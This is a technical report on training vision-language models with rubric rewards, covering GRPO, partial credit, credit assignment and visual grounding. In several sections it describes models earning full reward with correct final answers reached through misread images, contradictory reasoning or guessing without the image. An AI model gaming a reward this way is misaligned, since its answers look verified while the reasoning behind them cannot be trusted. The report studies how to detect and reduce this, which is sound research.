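# Rubric rewards for training vision-language models: partial credit, credit assignment and visual grounding

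## Background: how vision-language models are trained with rewards

A rubric reward is a way to train an AI model with a checklist. Developers break a good answer into short statements that a reader could judge true or false. A second model checks which statements hold for each answer the first model writes, and training makes answers that satisfy more of them more likely. Researchers developed the method mainly on text-only models. Since 2025 they have also applied it to vision-language models, which take images and text as input and write text.

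A user might give a vision-language model a bar chart and ask how much sales rose between 2021 and 2023. The model returns a few sentences of reasoning and a number, whose accuracy depends on how well the model read the two bars. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *V-Rubrics* that a single unsupported claim about a chart, document or crowded scene can change the final answer. Training usually scores only that answer. To understand what a rubric changes, it helps to know how any score changes a model.

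### Imitation and reward

A vision-language model writes its response one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each point it computes a probability for every possible next token from the image, the question and the tokens so far, and a sampling program picks one accordingly. The probability of a whole response is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens, as *Genesis* (2026), a paper on visual reasoning, sets out. Written factor by factor, it is

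$$\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid I, q)\,\times\,\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid I, q, y_1)\,\times\,\cdots\,\times\,\pi_\theta(y_T \mid I, q, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

Here $I$ is the image, $q$ is the question, $T$ is the length of the response in tokens, and $y_1$ to $y_T$ are the tokens in order. The model computes each probability given whatever is to the right of the vertical bar. $\pi_\theta$ is the model, called the "policy" in reinforcement learning, and $\theta$ is its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both change $\theta$ to make some responses more probable and others less, but they require developers to supply different things.

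In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply questions with written answers, and training raises the probability of each token in those answers. The model learns to imitate the examples, so it picks up both good and bad habits from them. Tian and colleagues started with supervised fine-tuning, training Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an openly available vision-language model with about 8 billion parameters, on 874,000 examples before using any rewards.

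In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, some procedure scores them, and the update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers therefore need a way to score answers, but they do not need reference answers for the model to copy. The model can also learn ways of answering that appear in no example. However, a score carries far less information than a written answer.

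The main choice is where the score comes from. The older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a separate reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses and uses that model's output as the score. *Tulu 3* (Lambert, Morrison et al., 2024), a report on a family of open language models, replaced the reward model with a checking function and introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR). For a mathematics problem, the function extracted the final answer from the response, compared it with the stored answer, and gave 10 points for a match and 0 otherwise.

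The gains were narrow. Their 8-billion-parameter model rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, but its average over all benchmarks rose only from 64.4 to 64.8. Their 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5% on GSM8K. Adding a learned reward model's scores to the check gave noisier and generally worse results, which is some evidence for using a check alone where one exists.

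The same scheme works for images with little change. In the setup that *Beyond Where to Look* (2026) describes, the model receives an image and a question, writes its reasoning between markers and puts its answer in a box, and a program compares the boxed answer with the stored one. This is an outcome reward, a single score for a whole response. "Verifiable" applies only to the boxed answer, and even that check is imperfect. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) observes that real checkers reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones.

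### One step of GRPO

Training uses the score to update the model's parameters, $\theta$. Lambert and colleagues did this with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second model, typically about as large as the first, to predict the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which removes the second model. Instead, the model answers the same question several times, and GRPO uses the average score of those answers as the expected reward. Most RLVR systems use GRPO, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025).

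A step begins with sampling. The model, as it currently stands, writes $G$ complete responses to one prompt. Each of these is a rollout. Shao and colleagues drew 64 per question, Tian and colleagues 12. Because the sampling is random, the rollouts differ in wording, in reasoning and often in their final answers. A scoring procedure then gives each rollout a reward, and the program converts the rewards into advantages:

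$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

In this formula, $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and the mean and standard deviation (std) are taken over the rewards in its group. The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards spread around the mean. The advantage $\hat{A}_{i,t}$ of token $t$ in rollout $i$ is the number of standard deviations by which the rollout's reward is above or below the group mean.

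Suppose the bar chart shows 40 for 2021 and 55 for 2023, so the correct answer is 15. If one of four rollouts gets it right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct rollout then has an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one has about −0.58. If three were right and one wrong, each correct rollout would have about +0.58 and the wrong one about −1.73. Each rollout with the rarer result is therefore encouraged or discouraged more strongly. Dividing by the standard deviation also makes the advantages the same whether a correct answer earns 1 point or 10.

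The right-hand side of the formula contains no $t$, so every token of a rollout receives the same advantage. If one of the wrong rollouts read both bars correctly but subtracted incorrectly, its correct readings get the same −0.58 as the subtraction. Shao and colleagues recognised that a single score at the end might not be enough for complex problems, and also described a version in which a reward model scores each reasoning step. In that version, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that end at or after it. Most later work uses the version with a single score per response as its baseline.

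The update itself comes last. For each token the program computes a ratio $\rho$, the token's probability under the parameters as they now are, divided by its probability when the model sampled it. The training objective, which the program tries to increase, includes for each token the term

$$\min\left(\rho\,\hat{A}_{i,t},\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_{i,t}\right)$$

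where "clip" holds $\rho$ inside a band of width $\varepsilon$ on either side of 1. With a positive advantage the term grows as the token becomes more probable, but only up to the edge of the band. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, a token from a good rollout gains nothing more once it is 20% more probable than it was at sampling. A token from a bad rollout likewise stops yielding any gain once its probability has fallen by 20%. The clipping keeps one batch of rollouts from moving the model very far.

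A separate penalty limits drift over many batches. The program subtracts $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. Tian and colleagues used a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model from which reinforcement learning began as the reference. They set $\beta$ to 0.01, while Shao and colleagues used 0.04. The penalty matters because a model can keep earning reward while getting worse at abilities the reward does not measure. Lambert and colleagues saw this with PPO, where runs that drifted further from the starting model typically had lower average benchmark scores.

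Under the advantage formula, a question contributes to learning only when its rollouts score differently, a point that recurs in work on rubrics. Suppose all four rollouts on the bar chart are wrong. The mean is 0 and every $r_i$ equals it, so every numerator is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so the fraction is strictly undefined. Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, set the advantage to zero in this case, and Tian and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator, which has the same result. With $\hat{A}_{i,t} = 0$, the clipped term is zero whatever the ratio, and only the drift penalty remains. The same happens when all four rollouts are right.

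*MR-IQA-2* (2026), a study that trains models to assess image quality, found such ties in 3,282 of 20,832 groups (15.75%). Ties can also become more common as training succeeds. *DAPO* (2025), a paper on a modified version of GRPO, found that the number of questions with every rollout correct kept rising during training. *DAPO* therefore discards groups that are all right or all wrong and keeps sampling until the batch is full. In *MR-IQA-2*, this method eliminated tied groups and improved accuracy somewhat, but it required 1.87 times as many rollouts and about 40% more training time per pass through the data, so the final system went back to ordinary GRPO.

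### Rubrics, judges and credit

The advantage formula works with any numerical reward $r_i$, not just a verdict on the final answer. *PrismaCoder* (2026), which trains models to write code that produces images, computes $r_i$ from a rubric and keeps the group normalisation unchanged. GRPO can therefore use a rubric reward with no change except to how $r_i$ is computed, although some methods also change how the advantage is assigned to tokens.

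The word "rubric" comes from education, where it means a marking scheme. In their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) define a rubric for language models as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing outputs. They distinguish coarse criteria, which take a graded score, from "atomic" ones, which take a yes or a no. In this report, a rubric is the list of items for one prompt, and each item is a short true-or-false statement about a response. For the bar chart, the items might be "states that the 2021 value is 40", "states that the 2023 value is 55" and "gives the increase as 15".

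A judge is a language model that decides whether a response satisfies an item. For some items, a deterministic verifier can replace the judge. The verifier is ordinary program code that extracts a value from the response and compares it with a stored target. It uses less compute and is more predictable than a judge, but it works only when the response states the value in a form the code can find.

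Partial credit rewards a response for the rubric items it satisfies, even when other items or the final answer are wrong. The rollout that read both bars correctly but subtracted incorrectly satisfies two of three items, whereas an outcome reward would give it nothing. When four rollouts all end in a wrong number, an outcome reward scores them equally and the group produces no update. With partial credit, the rollouts that read the bars correctly score above the ones that did not, so the group produces an update.

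Credit assignment, which is easily confused with partial credit, means deciding which parts of a response its reward or penalty should reinforce or discourage. A rollout can earn two thirds of the reward and still have that single value applied equally to all its tokens, including those in the incorrect subtraction. Partial credit alone therefore improves the comparison between rollouts but not between sentences within a rollout.

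A response is visually grounded when the image supports its claims. An ungrounded response can still reach the correct answer. If a question asks for the difference between two bars in a chart and the correct answer is 15, a response that misreads the bars as 30 and 45 also arrives at 15, and a reward that checks only the final answer gives it full marks.

### From fact checking to training

Researchers evaluated model outputs piece by piece before they trained models on the results of such checks. FActScore (Min and colleagues, 2023) evaluates the factual precision of long generated texts at the level of atomic facts. TIFA (Hu and colleagues, 2023) uses question answering to measure whether a generated image is faithful to the text that requested it, which is the reverse of a vision-language model's task. FaithScore (Jing and colleagues, 2024) checks vision-language models' answers for atomic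 errors about the image. Tian and colleagues cite all three as forerunners of their own method.

Rubrics, too, were first used for evaluation. In 2023, G-Eval had a language model grade text against explicit criteria. HealthBench, a 2025 medical benchmark, is the largest rubric-writing effort by human experts that Chen and colleagues describe. For it, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 conversations, or nearly ten per conversation. Developers now have language models write most rubrics, mainly because expert work like this is expensive.

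*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) traces the use of written criteria in training back to Constitutional AI (2022), in which a fixed list of principles guided an AI model's feedback on responses, and to Rule Based Rewards (2024), which turned short written rules into rewards for safe behaviour. Those principles were the same for every prompt. Rewards from rubrics specific to each prompt spread from 2025 on, and *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues, 2025) is the usual reference for text. Work on images followed within the year. In August 2026, Tian and colleagues combined rubric rewards with the approach of the earlier evaluation tools. Most of their rubric items are atomic statements about what an image shows, and a judge's verdicts on them are used in GRPO training.

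## Recognising what an outcome reward misses

In answer-only GRPO, the only reward for content is the correctness of the final answer. An invented example shows which errors this can hide. A bar chart shows a company's revenue as 40 in 2023 and 50 in 2024, and the question asks for the growth as a whole per cent. The increase of 10 is a quarter of 40, so the correct answer is 25%. The model writes four rollouts:

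| Rollout | 2023 bar read as | 2024 bar read as | Calculation | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 | 10 ÷ 40 | 25% | 1 | +1 |
| B | 60 | 75 | 15 ÷ 60 | 25% | 1 | +1 |
| C | 40 | 50 | 10 ÷ 50 | 20% | 0 | −1 |
| D | 40 | 60 | 20 ÷ 60 | 33.3% | 0 | −1 |

The rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a population standard deviation of 0.5, which gives the advantages in the last column.

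Rollout B misreads both bars but receives the same reward as A. Both values are 1.5 times too high, as could easily happen if the model misread the axis scale, so the percentage is unchanged. The update therefore makes the readings "60" and "75" more probable. Rollout C reads both bars correctly and errs only in dividing by the later year's revenue, yet the update makes its correct readings less probable along with the division. Rollout D misreads the 2024 bar, uses the same wrong divisor as C and gives a decimal where the question asked for a whole number, but it receives the same reward as C despite making three errors instead of one.

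The correct pair of readings gets +1 in A and −1 in C, while the pairs that contain a misreading get +1 in B and −1 in D. Both total zero, so nothing in this group pushes the model towards reading 40 and 50. Tian and colleagues call this a failure of credit assignment, since a single score cannot separate an unsupported claim about the image from a bad inference or a missed instruction. *MIRL* (2026) addresses the same problem by adding a separate reward for image descriptions. In *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026) address it by training a second model to pick out the claims in a response that the image contradicts.

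### A contradictory derivation with the right answer

*AutoRubric* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes two real responses that show the same pattern. The question shows a telescopic door as a row of identical rhombuses and asks how many there are. Each rhombus has sides of 0.4 units and an internal angle of 60°, and the extended door is 8.0 units wide. One response uses the 60° angle to conclude that each rhombus is as wide as its side is long, then divides 8.0 by 0.4 to get 20. The other also gets 20 from that division, but then halves it to 10 because each rhombus "has two sides" and adds 1 for the starting point to get 11. It then states that, on revising the structure, the number should be 20. Both responses end in the stored answer, so they earn the same reward.

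Jia and colleagues also tracked such contradictions during training, using a judge to check whether the conclusion of the reasoning matched the final answer. Under answer-only training, mismatches became more common over time, including those where the final answer was correct. The judge compared text only with text, so it would flag the second door response but not rollout B, whose answer follows from its false readings.

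### Does answer-only training improve perception?

In *Perception-R1*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this by having people read the models' responses. They trained two openly available models, Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on geometry problems with diagrams from the Geometry3K dataset, and rewarded only correct answers and correct formatting. Annotators examined responses from before and after training to the same 50 problems from MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical questions about images. They recorded a perception error when a response misdescribed something in the image that mattered for solving the problem.

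Qwen2.5-VL answered 30 of the 50 problems correctly before training and 38 after, but the number with correct perception rose only from 22 to 24. Perception errors appeared in 11 of the 30 correct responses before training and 15 of the 38 after, so rollouts like B were common. For Qwen2-VL, the number of correct answers rose from 19 to 28, and the number of problems with correct perception rose from 19 to 23.

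Xiao and colleagues tested whether these changes in perception exceeded chance using McNemar's test, which uses only the problems where the result changed. For Qwen2.5-VL, perception improved on four problems and worsened on two (p = 0.69). For Qwen2-VL, it improved on five and worsened on one (p = 0.22). Neither result is significant, but this is weak evidence that perception stayed the same, because with six changed problems p falls below 0.05 only if all six change in the same direction. Both models improved slightly, and 50 problems are too few to distinguish a small real gain from none.

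Xiao and colleagues then added a reward for perception. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved the training problems, and a text model extracted facts about each diagram, such as the length of a line, from the correct solutions. During training, a judge checked which of these facts each rollout contained, and the fraction present became part of the reward. This amounts to a rubric made up almost entirely of visual items. On the same 50 problems, the resulting model's perception was better than the untrained model's on ten and worse on two (p = 0.04). Adding the perception reward to otherwise identical training raised accuracy from 53.0% to 54.3% on MathVerse, another benchmark of visual mathematics, and from 40.1% to 42.4% on MMMU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. The result depended on the judge, since with a 7-billion-parameter one the trained model did worse on MathVerse than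 the untrained model.

A larger test, in *Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026), gives firmer evidence about answer-only training. The researchers trained one version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on Geometry3K with the real diagrams and another with a plain gray canvas in place of every diagram, then tested both with real images. Training with diagrams raised accuracy by 23.8 percentage points, and training without them raised it by 12.5, about half as much. At 7 billion parameters, training without diagrams produced 78% of the gain from training with them. The larger model could therefore make most of its gain on this benchmark without learning anything from a diagram.

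Perception can also get worse while answers improve. In two longer runs of the 3-billion-parameter model, Ye and colleagues also trained the image encoder. Benchmark accuracy rose from 17.5% to about 44%, while accuracy at finding a named point in a plot and reading its coordinate fell from 45.5% to about 41%. The 7-billion-parameter model improved by 3.5 points on the same plots in a shorter run with real diagrams, so perception does not always get worse.

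*What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) reports a related mismatch in three families of published models. Average benchmark accuracy rose after fine-tuning and again after reinforcement learning, but the paper's separate measure of vision did not rise consistently. That measure counts a question only if the model answers correctly with the image and incorrectly with a black image in its place. A model that gets better at answering without the image can therefore lose points even if it reads images as well as before, so this result is harder to interpret than the gray-canvas comparison.

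### The argument from averages

The best objection is that one group of four rollouts proves little. A model that reads the chart correctly will answer correctly more often, so over many groups an outcome reward should reinforce correct reading without checking it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) supports the equivalent claim about text models with a theorem, and reports that training on answers alone raised scores on a measure that requires both the answer and the written reasoning to be correct.

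Some invented numbers show how the argument works. Suppose the model reads a chart correctly in half its rollouts. After a correct reading it gives the right answer 60% of the time, with slips in calculation accounting for the rest. After a misreading it guesses among four options and is right 25% of the time. The gap between the two success rates is 0.35, and this is the signal available for learning to read. Overall, 42.5% of answers are correct, so in a large group each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.16 and each wrong one about −0.86. The average advantages are then

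$$\text{correct reading: } 0.60 \times 1.16 - 0.40 \times 0.86 \approx +0.35$$

$$\text{misreading: } 0.25 \times 1.16 - 0.75 \times 0.86 \approx -0.35$$

(These also come to 0.35, which is a coincidence of the numbers chosen.) The objection is right that training encourages correct reading on average. But training also discourages 40% of the correct readings and encourages 25% of the misreadings. In a group of twelve rollouts with six of each kind, the misreadings produce at least as many correct answers as the correct readings about one time in six. With two of each kind, this happens in 39% of groups.

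Noise of this sort averages out over enough groups. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses GRPO with an imperfect check. In its model, the outcome depends on the rate at which the check accepts right responses minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. If this difference is positive, training drives out the wrong responses, and the noise mostly affects how long that takes. If we treat the final answer as a noisy check on the reading, the difference here is the same 0.35. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found the predicted pattern with naturally occurring errors. In three model families, a check that accepted some wrong responses but still separated right from wrong on average did not make wrong responses more common.

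The objection therefore holds only for errors that usually spoil the answer. If the model misreads the scale of the axis, as in B, but then calculates as reliably as it would have from the true values, its success rate is the same as after a correct reading. The gap for that error is zero, and more rollouts do not help. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on imperfect verifiers, makes the general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

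The argument also requires that the answer depend on what the model wrote about the image. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) gives reason to doubt this, at least for text. On some tasks, cutting the written reasoning short left the model's answers almost unchanged, and answer-only training did not generally make the reasoning more important to the answer. If a model can reach 25% without using its written readings, the reward does little to make those readings correct.

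The annotations by Xiao and colleagues give a rough estimate of the gap in practice. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL answered correctly in 19 of the 22 cases with correct perception (86%) and 11 of the 28 with a perception error (39%). After training, the figures were 96% and 58%, so the gap shrank from 0.47 to 0.38. For Qwen2-VL, it grew from 0.66 to 0.81. These counts mix easy and hard problems, and easy ones are more likely to have both correct perception and a correct answer. GRPO compares rollouts on a single question, where the gap may well be smaller.

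Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training*. They trained two models of about 2 billion parameters on Sudoku grids and graph-colouring problems drawn as images. The models had to transcribe the image before solving the problem, so a program could check the transcription and the solution separately. The outcome reward correlated at 0.34 to 0.43 with correct transcription and at 0.65 to 1.00 with correct reasoning. Reinforcement learning improved reasoning more than perception in all four combinations of model and task.

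When Wu and colleagues gave part of the reward for the transcription itself, final accuracy rose by 2.0 to 6.0 points in three of the four combinations and fell by 1.6 points in the other. Those figures use the best of several weightings, so they somewhat overstate the method's benefit. In a trial on ordinary visual questions, where a judge scored perception, accuracy rose by 1.3 points on MathVerse and 0.9 on MMMU-Pro but did not improve on HallusionBench, a test of false claims about images. An outcome reward therefore provides some signal about perception, though less than about reasoning, and checking perception directly seems to recover a modest amount of accuracy.

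### Why multiple choice makes it worse

In the worked example, the model succeeded 25% of the time after a misreading because it could guess. If it had to write the answer itself and a misreading almost never led to the right one, the gap would be close to 0.60. With only two options, guessing would succeed half the time, and the gap would shrink to 0.10.

Answer options also let a model choose the correct answer after calculating a wrong one. Suppose the chart question offered 5%, 25%, 50% and 75%. In rollout C, the model's result of 20% would not be on the list, so it might choose 25% as the nearest value. In D, it might do the same with 33.3%. All four rollouts would then be marked correct, and the group would produce no update.

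Ye and colleagues measured how well the untrained 3-billion-parameter model could answer without images. On MathVerse's multiple-choice questions, its accuracy was 46.5% with the image and 39.4% without it, compared with 26.0% for random guessing. After subtracting the guessing rate from both figures, the model kept about two thirds of its accuracy without the image. On questions where it had to write its own answer, it kept about one third. However, requiring written answers does not always ensure that a model needs the image. Another model, Gemma-3, kept about three quarters of its accuracy without images on the written-answer questions of ViRL39K, the collection that Jia and colleagues used for training.

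Evidence from finished models is less clear. Jia and colleagues found many correct answers with contradictory reasoning on WeMath, a mathematics benchmark. They suggest this is probably because WeMath has many multiple-choice questions and models are generally more accurate on it. For one model, VL-Rethinker, such answers made up 7.8% of all responses on WeMath and 5.4% on the harder MathVision. But VL-Rethinker also answered far more WeMath questions correctly. Among its correct answers, about 11% had contradictory reasoning on WeMath and about 17% on MathVision, so this comparison does not show that multiple-choice questions caused the contradictions.

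### When an outcome reward is enough

Tian and colleagues accept that outcome rewards work well when correctness is directly verifiable. The second half of Ye and colleagues' study shows that outcome rewards can also teach a model to read images, provided the question can't be answered any other way. The researchers generated plots of labelled points and asked, for example, for the x-coordinate of the lowest point. The model had to find the point before it could read the value. Without the image, the untrained model almost never answered correctly, so the gap between correct reading and misreading was close to its maximum.

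Ordinary GRPO, with rewards only for the correct answer and format, raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 42.5% to 87.5% on plots with more points than any in training. In a comparison after 30 training steps, training on gray canvases produced almost none of the gain. Ye and colleagues also ran a version with a written description of the plot in the prompt, which let the model work out the answer from the text. The model earned nearly full reward during training, but its accuracy from the image alone improved by only 12.0 points, compared with 32.3 without the description. The reward was the same in both versions, but the model learned to read the plot better when it needed the image to answer.

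An outcome reward is therefore a reasonable choice when a misreading nearly always spoils the answer and the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Developers can arrange this by changing the question. If the chart question asked only for the 2024 revenue, rollout B would receive no reward. But when Ye and colleagues trained only on their constructed plots, accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 50.9% to 41.9%, although a mixture with one third constructed plots avoided the loss and kept over 80% of the gain. Their evidence for the approach is also limited to coordinate plots. A question about growth needs two readings and a division, and asking for one reading at a time would no longer train the model to combine them.

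## Writing rubric items from a reference answer

With a rubric, developers can keep the question about revenue growth whole and still reward each bar reading and the division separately. A language model usually writes the items from the reference answer, which is the stored answer to a training question, sometimes with its reasoning. However, Tyagi and colleagues trained with items written by people, and RuCL, another method from 2026, uses general items that suit many questions.

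Chen and colleagues cite evidence from Shen and colleagues (2026) that low-quality rubrics can mislead reward models and make evaluation less accurate.

### Choosing the questions

Tian and colleagues built a training set, V-Rubrics 50K, of 50,248 examples, each with an image, a question, a reference answer and a rubric. They took the questions from 17 existing datasets, which cover charts, diagrams, documents, geometry, counting and school subjects. Two collections of general visual reasoning problems, ThinkLite and ThinkLite-Hard, supply 43% of the examples, while the five chart datasets together supply 10%.

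A program removed duplicates and records with missing fields, invalid images, trivial tasks or poor language. The program's rules check whether a record is well formed, but not whether its reference answer is true.

The fine-tuned model from which reinforcement learning would later start then answered each remaining question eight times. The number of correct answers determined the difficulty grade:

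| Correct answers out of 8 | Grade | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hard | 18,121 | 36.1% |
| 1 to 5 | Medium | 25,306 | 50.4% |
| 6 or 7 | Simple | 6,821 | 13.6% |
| 8 | Discarded | none | none |

The model got over a third of the example questions wrong in all eight attempts. Partial credit can help most on these questions, because an outcome reward tends to give every rollout in a group the same score. However, the model can also score 0/8 because the reference answer is wrong, and a rubric based on that answer would contain the same mistake.

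Because Tian and colleagues graded only final answers, discarding the easiest questions probably removed some where a rubric would have added information. Some of the eight correct answers to such an easy question may resemble rollout B's, which reached 25% by misreading two bars.

### Turning a reference into items

For each selected example, Tian and colleagues gave Gemini-3-Pro, a vision-language model from Google, the image, the question and the reference answer. They instructed it to treat the reference as ideal but not necessarily exhaustive, and to use it only as guidance. The model returned a list of items, each with four fields:

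- name: a short label that identifies the item
- description: the statement to judge, which begins with one of four importance labels
- weight: a number for the item's importance
- type: visual faithfulness (agreement with the image), reasoning consistency (validity of inferences) or instruction following (obedience to the prompt)

The label "Essential" marks a requirement without which the response is useless. "Important" marks one that affects the quality of the reasoning or the answer, so a response that misses it may still be partly correct. "Optional" marks something useful but not critical, such as a preferred format. Items with these three labels have weights from 1 to 5. "Pitfall" marks a common mistake or invented detail that the response should avoid, and has a weight of −1 or −2.

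Tian and colleagues set four design principles for the items. Visual items must refer to something a person could check in the image, such as an object, a count, printed text or a chart value. Each item must be self-contained, so the judge can decide it without consulting the reference answer. Together, the items must cover the intermediate facts and steps as well as the final answer. More central items must have greater weight.

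Here is how the rubric for the question about revenue growth might look in this format:

| Name | Description | Weight | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue_2023 | Important: States that revenue in 2023 was 40 | 3 | Visual faithfulness |
| Revenue_2024 | Important: States that revenue in 2024 was 50 | 3 | Visual faithfulness |
| Growth_base | Important: Divides the increase by the 2023 value | 3 | Reasoning consistency |
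| Whole_percent | Optional: Gives the growth as a whole per cent | 1 | Instruction following |
| Other_values | Pitfall: Does not give any other value for either bar | −2 | Visual faithfulness |

The rubric has no item for the final answer of 25%, because Tian and colleagues reward that separately. Their instructions do allow items for the final answer.

Each of the four rollouts passes a different set of items. Rollout A passes all five. Rollout C read the bars correctly but divided by the 2024 value, so it fails only the division item. Rollout B fails both reading items and the pitfall item, but it passes the division item because 15 ÷ 60 uses its own value for 2023. Rollout D fails the items for the 2024 reading, the division, the whole per cent and the pitfall.

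The pitfall item distinguishes a wrong value from a missing one, which the first two items can't do because either error fails at least one of them. A response that gives 25% without mentioning either bar value fails both reading items but satisfies the pitfall item. The pitfall item also catches a response that first states 40 and later calculates with 60.

Gemini-3-Pro wrote 352,938 items for the dataset, or about seven per example. An average example has about four items on visual faithfulness (59.3% of the total), two on reasoning consistency (28.7%) and one on instruction following (11.9%). Tian and colleagues instructed the model to make visual items the majority, so these proportions do not show where models most often go wrong. The emphasis is still reasonable, given Wu and colleagues' finding that an outcome reward tracks perception less closely than reasoning.

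### Wording an item

Tian and colleagues also set rules for wording. They banned phrases such as "gives the correct answer" and required the expected content instead, as in "States the answer is 42" or, for a multiple-choice question, "Identifies (A)". Applied to the chart question, the contrast looks like this:

| Vague | Explicit |
|---|---|
| Reads the chart correctly | States that revenue in 2023 was 40 |
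| Uses the right method | Divides the increase by the 2023 value |
| Gives the correct answer | States that the growth is 25% |
| Follows the instructions | Gives the growth as a whole per cent |

Explicit wording matters because the judge in V-Rubrics receives the response and the item but not the image. With the item "Reads the chart correctly", it could only assess whether the reading sounded plausible, whereas with "States that revenue in 2023 was 40", it only has to look for that claim in the response. The drawback is that the item becomes the standard for what is true, so the judge cannot detect a wrong number in it.

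An item should also contain only one claim. The item "Reads both bars correctly and divides by the 2023 value" would fail rollouts B, C and D alike, which removes the partial credit the rubric is meant to provide.

### Merging drafts from several models

A rubric written by one model can contain that model's mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called RLR3, in which several models independently draft a rubric from the image, the question and the reference answer. A further step merges the drafts, with instructions to keep only items that most drafts agree on, remove duplicate and irrelevant ones, and make sure that every stored value is correct.

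RLR3 classifies items as "essential" or "additional", with weights from 1 to 3. Essential items cover what the question asks for. Additional items cover relevant facts in the image, background knowledge and intermediate steps. In the chart question, the growth of 25% would be essential and the two bar readings would probably be additional. In V-Rubrics, by contrast, such readings make up most of the items.

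The two methods also store the expected value in different places. V-Rubrics includes the number 40 in the item, while an RLR3 item would say "States the revenue for 2023" and a separate field would hold the 40. Yu and colleagues keep the value out of the item because, for many items, a model has to extract the number from the response before a deterministic verifier compares it with the target. A model that could see the target might return 40 even if the response never mentioned it.

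Before finishing a draft, each model must confirm that the reference answer satisfies every essential item. Any essential item it fails is either wrong or unnecessary. For example, this check would catch an essential item that required one decimal place when the reference answer was "25%". Yu and colleagues use the check only where they trust the stored answer.

The check is less useful for intermediate facts. A reference that consists only of "25%" does not mention 40 or 50, so it would fail both bar-reading items if they were essential. Applying the check strictly therefore moves such items into the additional class, which is not checked. A false bar reading could then stay in the rubric unless the merging step removed it.

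Yu and colleagues selected their questions after writing the rubrics. They had the untrained model answer each question eight times and kept the question only if at least one rollout earned nothing on an essential item. Of the 38,870 problems in ViRL39K, 9,551 passed. If failures on additional items had also counted, 16,444 would have passed. On the other 6,893, the model sometimes earned nothing on an additional item but always earned some credit on every essential one. These could include problems where the model sometimes misread a chart but still got the answer right. The selection could therefore lose the same kind of question that Tian and colleagues lost by discarding those with eight correct answers, even though rubrics were available.

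RLR3's rubrics average 3.19 items in the 18,251 examples that Yu and colleagues used to train their judge, which is fewer than in V-Rubrics. The difference may be partly because they told the drafting models not to count a point twice or split it too finely. But the questions also differ, so we can't tell from the counts alone which method writes better rubrics.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may omit intermediate visual evidence, especially for visual puzzles where the drafting models have only the final answer to work from. They offer this as an explanation for a smaller gain over answer-only training on OpenMMR, one of their three training sets. But in their own averages, the gain was largest on OpenMMR (1.7 points, against 1.3 and 0.8 on the other two). The gain was smallest on DeepVision, which also contains visual puzzles, so the explanation might apply there, but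 they did not test it.

### Using the model's own successful solutions

Jia and colleagues designed AutoRubric to work without a reference with written reasoning or a stronger vision-language model. They reasoned that a step that appears in many correct solutions to a problem is probably necessary, while one that appears in only a single solution may be a detour or a mistake.

Jia and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B for one pass through ViRL39K with an ordinary outcome reward, so that it would solve more problems. The resulting model then answered each problem eight times. When more than three answers were correct, a larger text-only model, gpt-oss-120b, compared the successful solutions and wrote their shared steps as rubric items. They instructed it to check every calculation, leave out wrong ones even if they appeared in several solutions, and return no rubric if the solutions contained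 too many errors or contradictions.

This produced rubrics for 26,144 of the 38,870 problems (67.3%), with an average of 3.47 items each. The items average 23 words because each states a reasoning step in full. Jia and colleagues prefer full statements to the approach of an earlier method, R1-VL, which used short key phrases and so came close to checking for keywords.

The other 12,726 problems received no rubric, including every problem the model solved in fewer than four of eight attempts. Under the same rule, none of Tian and colleagues' 18,121 hard examples would have a rubric, nor would their medium examples with one to three correct answers. A method that starts from the reference answer can produce rubric items for problems the model has never solved.

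AutoRubric has an advantage on problems the model solves reliably. V-Rubrics discards a problem with eight correct solutions, but such a problem gives AutoRubric the most material for finding shared steps. When every answer in a group is correct, rubric items based on those steps can still separate sound solutions from contradictory ones, such as the solution to the door problem in which the model calculated 11 and then gave 20 as its answer.

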